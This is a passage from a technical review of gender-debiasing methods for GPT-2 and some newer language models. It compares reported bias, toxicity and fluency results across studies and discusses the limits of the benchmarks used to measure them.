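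UDDIA reduced the regard gap from 3.74 to 2.28, while the gap in Tong and colleagues' paired models rose from 0.56 to 1.20, so UDDIA's higher final gap does not mean it did worse. The two studies also used different prompts, and Yang and colleagues averaged UDDIA's gaps over two sets of them. The studies' language-modelling scores differ by far more than debiasing usually changes them. One difference in how these were measured is that Tong and colleagues used only StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items.

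The held-out perplexities differ partly because Yang and colleagues split WikiText-2 into passages of at most 200 tokens. The human scores are not comparable either, because raters scored fluency out of 5 in one study and overall quality out of 6 in another.

Changes from each study's own baseline are safer to compare, but only when the measure, prompts and model size are similar. UDDIA raised the perplexity of generated text by 12%, while the paired models raised perplexity on held-out text by 5%. Because these are different measures, we can't tell from them which method reduces fluency more. To find out, researchers would need to run both methods on the same version of GPT-2, over a range of debiasing strengths, and have the same people rate the text.

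## Checking what else the debiasing changed

A debiased GPT-2 can do well on the main tests of bias and fluency but get worse in ways those tests don't measure. Further checks should cover other uses of the model, unfamiliar prompts, toxic text, bias against other groups, and whether the model keeps the gender information that a sentence needs to make sense.

### Word representations and classifiers

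Other software often uses GPT-2's internal representations of words instead of its text. Gupta and colleagues had retrained models on gender-swapped text, and these models wrote about women and men almost equally often. The researchers then tested whether the models were also fairer when other software used their representations.

Their first test, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), checks whether the model represents some subjects as closer to men and others as closer to women. For each word $w$, such as "office", the program compares its vector with those of male names $A$ and female names $B$:

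$$s(w)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,b)$$

It then compares career words $X$ with family words $Y$:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of }s\text{ over }X\cup Y}$$

An effect size $d$ of 0 means no difference, a value above 0.5 counts as medium, and one above 0.8 counts as large. GPT-2 gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the test repeats the calculation with many sentences and pools the results. Two further comparisons set mathematics and science against the arts, using words such as "man" and "girl" instead of names.

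In the second test, a classifier predicted which of 28 professions a person had from a short biography. Gupta and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. For each profession, they compared the true-positive rates for women and men, meaning the share of each group that the classifier identified correctly. If it identified 80% of male surgeons but only 70% of female ones, the gap for surgeons would be 0.10. The table gives the average gap over all professions.

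| Model | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts | Classifier accuracy | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, original | 0.326 | −0.139 | −0.040 | 0.818 | 0.106 |
| GPT-2 small, swapped text only | 0.218 | 0.162 | 0.752 | 0.817 | 0.103 |
| GPT-2 small, swapped text and max | 0.293 | 0.325 | 0.268 | 0.818 | 0.107 |
| DistilGPT-2, no debiasing | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 | 0.815 | 0.100 |
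| DistilGPT-2, swapped text and max | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 | 0.817 | 0.102 |

Debiasing did not consistently improve the representations. GPT-2 small's career effect shrank slightly with swapped text and max merging, but its effects for mathematics and science grew. With swapped text alone, the science effect reached 0.752, nearly a large effect.

The classifier was about equally unfair with all nine models tested, with a gap between 0.098 and 0.109. Deleting words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies reduced the gap much more, to 0.066 with DistilGPT-2, while accuracy stayed at 0.815.

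This is probably because the classifier learns its own bias from the biographies. If most surgeons in its training data are men, "he" is useful evidence that someone is a surgeon. A debiased GPT-2 still has to represent the difference between "he" and "she" to write grammatical English, so the classifier can use it. The classification result therefore doesn't contradict the improvement in generated text, but anyone who uses a debiased GPT-2 to build a tool for sorting job applications has to test and correct that tool separately.

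### New prompts and toxic text

Debiasing may work only on sentences like those used to develop it, which can be checked by rewording the test. *BiasEdit* (2025) trains small networks to edit a model's weights so that stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options become equally probable, then replaces key words in the test sentences with synonyms. On the reworded gender items, GPT-2 medium's stereotype score was 52.53 both before and after editing, though a score so close to the ideal of 50 left little to correct. Its score for religion improved from 64.30 to 55.82. The newer Mistral-7B got worse on gender, going from 48.20 to 58.17.

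A harder test uses prompts from a different source. Yang and colleagues took 175 openings that mention a man or a woman from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text for testing whether models produce toxic language. They made a second version of each with the gendered word swapped, and ran GPT-2 large on both. They compared four debiasing methods with four methods for reducing toxicity:

- DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text.
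- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
- DExperts, which Tong and colleagues adapted for their paired small models, uses one model trained on toxic text and one trained on non-toxic text.
- A version of UDDIA targets toxicity instead of gender bias.

They also tested a version of UDDIA that targets both problems.

| Method | Perplexity | Toxicity rate | Perplexity gap | Regard gap | Toxicity gap |
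|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2 large) | 24.57 | 71.4% | 5.50 | 0.81 | 20.6% |
| Trigger phrase | 33.08 | 40.9% | 5.29 | 0.25 | 24.6% |
| Self-debiasing | 28.14 | 60.0% | 4.36 | 0.85 | 29.7% |
| A-INLP | 87.04 | 36.0% | 25.14 | 0.40 | 35.4% |
| UDDIA for gender bias | 22.68 | 40.0% | 3.41 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| DAPT | 32.57 | 52.6% | 6.35 | 0.77 | 25.1% |
| PPLM | 34.95 | 70.9% | 10.46 | 0.73 | 27.4% |
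| DExperts | 30.82 | 19.7% | 6.26 | 0.87 | 20.0% |
| UDDIA for toxicity | 22.84 | 28.3% | 2.84 | 1.14 | 24.6% |
| UDDIA for both | 22.72 | 10.0% | 3.10 | 0.24 | 15.4% |

Yang and colleagues found that A-INLP, which uses a projection to remove gender information from GPT-2's representation of the text, raised perplexity to three and a half times its original value. In their tests of GPT-2 small with simple templates and BOLD prompts, the rise was only 62%. They suggest that the projection, learned from other texts, did not generalise to the prompts that gave the larger rise. Their version of A-INLP also gave implausible results in the held-out test, so a fault in the code could have contributed. Whatever the cause, testing only familiar prompts would have badly underestimated the rise in perplexity.

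All four debiasing methods made GPT-2 less toxic, but none came close to the 10.0% achieved by targeting gender bias and toxicity together. The combined method also had the smallest regard gap, but it was as slow as the version that targeted toxicity alone.

Some methods for reducing toxicity appear to make the model treat women and men less equally. UDDIA for toxicity widened the regard gap from 0.81 to 1.14, and PPLM nearly doubled the perplexity gap. DAPT and DExperts also widened the perplexity gap, but roughly in proportion to the rise in overall perplexity. The gap was 22% of average perplexity for the original model, 19% for DAPT, 20% for DExperts and 30% for PPLM.

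The toxicity gaps need more caution. Every published value is a whole number of 175ths, so the measure is probably the share of prompt pairs in which only one version led to toxic text. This share can change without any change in how the model treats gender. If the two versions of a prompt each produced toxic text independently with probability $q$, they would disagree with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

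If the male and female versions are each toxic with probability $q$, independently of each other, the chance that exactly one is toxic is $2q(1-q)$. This is 41% at $q=71\%$, 50% at $q=50\%$ and 18% at $q=10\%$. Reducing toxicity from 71% to 40% can therefore widen the measured gap, and reducing it to 10% can narrow it, even if the model treats both genders identically. UDDIA for both has the smallest toxicity gap at least partly because it produced so little toxic text. Counting the cases where only the male version was toxic separately from those where only the female version was would show whether one gender fared worse.

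The sample is also small. If the interpretation above is right, the rise from 20.6% to 24.6% with UDDIA for toxicity is a change from 36 pairs to 43, which could easily be due to chance.

### Bias against other groups

A correction for gender could make GPT-2 more biased about race or religion. Tong and colleagues checked this by applying their paired small models to GPT-2 small. They trained pairs on sentences about gender, race or religion, and measured the stereotype score for all three each time. In most cases, debiasing for one attribute also reduced bias on the others, and training on all three kinds of sentences gave the best overall result. Gender was an exception, which they link to the small improvements in its stereotype score throughout their experiments.

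This is encouraging, but each result comes from a single run scored on StereoSet's faulty items. All the training sentences came from Reddit, so each pair may have learned to avoid the same crude language. A lower stereotype score also doesn't rule out other harm to a group. On GPT-2 medium, the pair trained on religion narrowed the regard gap between religious groups from 8.06 to 3.23 but widened the toxicity gap from 4.39 to 5.89.

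Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) were more pessimistic in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, where they found that debiasing for one attribute frequently increased bias on others or made the model worse at recognising sensible sentences. They applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters, targeting one kind of bias at a time and measuring bias on gender, profession, race and religion. None of the models was GPT-2, but one was GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open model slightly smaller than GPT-2 XL.

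The two studies tested different methods. Chand and colleagues tested four, two of which find a direction that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then remove it from the model's internal state. Chand and colleagues computed this direction from the last layer but also removed it from earlier layers, where it may represent something else. Their other two methods were the weight editing from *BiasEdit* and a written instruction to avoid stereotypes. Paired small models don't remove a direction, so they may damage other information less.

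Chand and colleagues also used StereoSet's faulty next-sentence items, which Tong and colleagues left out. Only 78 of these items concern religion, so if the true score were 50, chance alone could move the result by about 11 points in either direction. For the 242 gender items, the margin is about 6 points. A reliable check for other groups needs many more examples, and preferably generated text.

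Neither study is enough to predict what a particular correction will do to GPT-2, so anyone who debiases the model for gender should repeat the regard and toxicity tests with prompts about race and religion and compare the results with the original model's. If the debiased model does worse on another group, adding data about that group may help, but success with gender doesn't guarantee success there. When Gupta and colleagues extended their swapping method to names and words associated with four racial groups, the improvement was smaller than for gender.

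### Gender information that should remain

A fair model should have no strong preference between "he" and "she" after "The salesperson laughed because", but it should choose "he" after "The king laughed because". Debiasing that makes the pronouns equally likely in both sentences removes a stereotype from the first but introduces an error in the second. GPT-2 can make such mistakes after debiasing, as when text generated with UDDIA called a man "a waitress".

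Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to separate these two kinds of gender information in Llama 2 7B and 13B and Llama 3 8B. They started from an existing technique that removes information $Z$ from a model's internal state $X$ with as little change as possible:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,Z)=0$$

The constraint makes the edited state uncorrelated with the stereotype. Because the directions that carry stereotypes and factual gender overlap, this edit can also remove factual gender. The dual method therefore keeps the directions that carry much more factual gender than stereotype. The researchers found these directions using 219 professions with a gender stereotype and 13 factual pairs such as "king" and "queen".

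They measured the result on other words with the formula

$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b_0$$

where $x_s$ describes how stereotypically male or female a word is, and $x_f$ whether it refers to a man or a woman by definition. Both run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Good debiasing should lower the coefficient $a_s$ and leave $a_f$ unchanged. In the table, "plain" is the method without protection for factual gender.

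| Model | $a_s$: original | Plain | Dual | $a_f$: original | Plain | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

The dual method roughly halved the effect of stereotypes, but it also reduced the effect of factual gender by 36% to 40%. Limisiewicz and colleagues describe factual gender as preserved "to a significant extent", which is true only in comparison with the plain method. On Llama 3 8B, the dual method kept more factual information than the plain method, but the stereotype effect was also much larger, at 0.140 instead of 0.084. Held-out perplexity would not have revealed the loss of factual information, since it rose only from 19.68 to 19.90 for Llama 2 13B.

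Losing factual gender matters more in languages that mark it on many words. The researchers also edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model based on Llama 2, and tested how often it gave professions the right gender in Czech. The plain method widened the gap in accuracy between men and women from 2.1 to 17.7 points. With stronger protection for factual gender, the gap was 7.2 points.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied a related question using Google's nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B. They had the model assign a gender to first names, where gender is relevant, and to professions, where it is not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find and switch off the features that most influenced its answers about names.

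Bias about professions fell by 6.1%, and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. This suggests that a method can reduce a stereotype without making the model worse at identifying which names are usually female. But the correction was small, and most professions showed no change. The same approach reduced racial bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Another way of choosing features lowered accuracy by 14.5% and reduced racial bias only slightly.

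Shan and Mueller also found that switching off features related to education made the model's answers about gender and race less biased, but its bias about the education that different jobs require rose by 75.5%. It began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for too many professions.

Neither study tested GPT-2, and both measured single pronouns or labels instead of continuous prose, but their tests are easy to adapt. One can compare $P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})$ before and after debiasing for professions, for words such as "king" and "aunt", and for people whose pronoun appears earlier in the prompt. The difference should shrink for professions and remain for the others. Longer continuations are also worth reading, because the model may start with the right pronoun and change it later.

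### Results from newer models

Results from newer models show how misleading a test on single words can be. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and three small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 3B. A judge scored each proposed word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for usefulness, which here mainly meant fluency. In the most successful method, the judge also explained what was wrong with a biased word, and the model proposed another.

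When the models filled a single gap in an English sentence, this worked for all four of them. Llama's fairness score rose from 0.557 to 0.920, and its usefulness rose from 0.960 to 0.977. When the models wrote 20 words freely, GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to between 0.64 and 0.65 with the two best methods, and its usefulness stayed above 0.78. But the small models lost much of their usefulness, and Llama's usefulness score fell as low as 0.14 when the judge picked the best of several candidate words. Raheem suggests that choosing text word by word made it harder for the small models to form coherent sentences.

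The open-ended test had only ten prompts, three of them about gender, and no human ratings. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, so it scored its own writing. In one example, nurses look to a new lead surgeon for guidance. The judge gave a fairness score of 0.30 to text that called the surgeon "him" and 1.00 to text that used "her". A model that always made the surgeon a woman would get a perfect score on such a prompt, although it would be as one-sided as a model that always made the surgeon a man.

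These results don't show that GPT-2 would lose as much. GPT-2 is much smaller than any of the three open models, but it normally writes one token at a time, whereas Raheem's method repeatedly prompted chat models for the next word. UDDIA, like Raheem's method, makes its corrections during generation, and people rated the text it produced with GPT-2 almost as fluent as the original model's. The results are still further evidence that gap-filling tests such as StereoSet can miss severe damage to longer text.

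Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found only a small loss of quality when they debiased newer models with prompts. The models answered multiple-choice questions about which of two people a pronoun referred to, and GPT-4 rated the fluency and coherence of the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.74 without debiasing, 4.60 with a prompt method that first replaces gendered terms with neutral ones, 4.53 with a statement that most people in a profession have the less stereotypical gender, and 4.31 with a statement that all of them do.

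Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that debiasing did not significantly affect fluency and coherence. The losses are small, but with more than 3,100 questions and five runs of each, they are too large to be due to chance. Multiple-choice answers also leave little room for bad writing, so the ratings are almost no evidence of how debiasing affects the writing in stories or biographies.

The prompts were also unreliable. The statement about "all" members of a profession reduced the measured bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 18.1%, but raised it from 9.9% to 29.0% in the larger Llama 3 70B, because the larger model now favoured the opposite stereotypes. The effects of Hsu and colleagues' weight edits also varied across Llama and Qwen models.

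OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to follow instructions, so there is little reason to expect the same prompts to debias it. The differences between the two Llama models are more relevant to GPT-2. A method that works on GPT-2 small may fail or overcorrect on GPT-2 XL, so a researcher who switches to a different model size needs to repeat the checks, including those on open-ended text.
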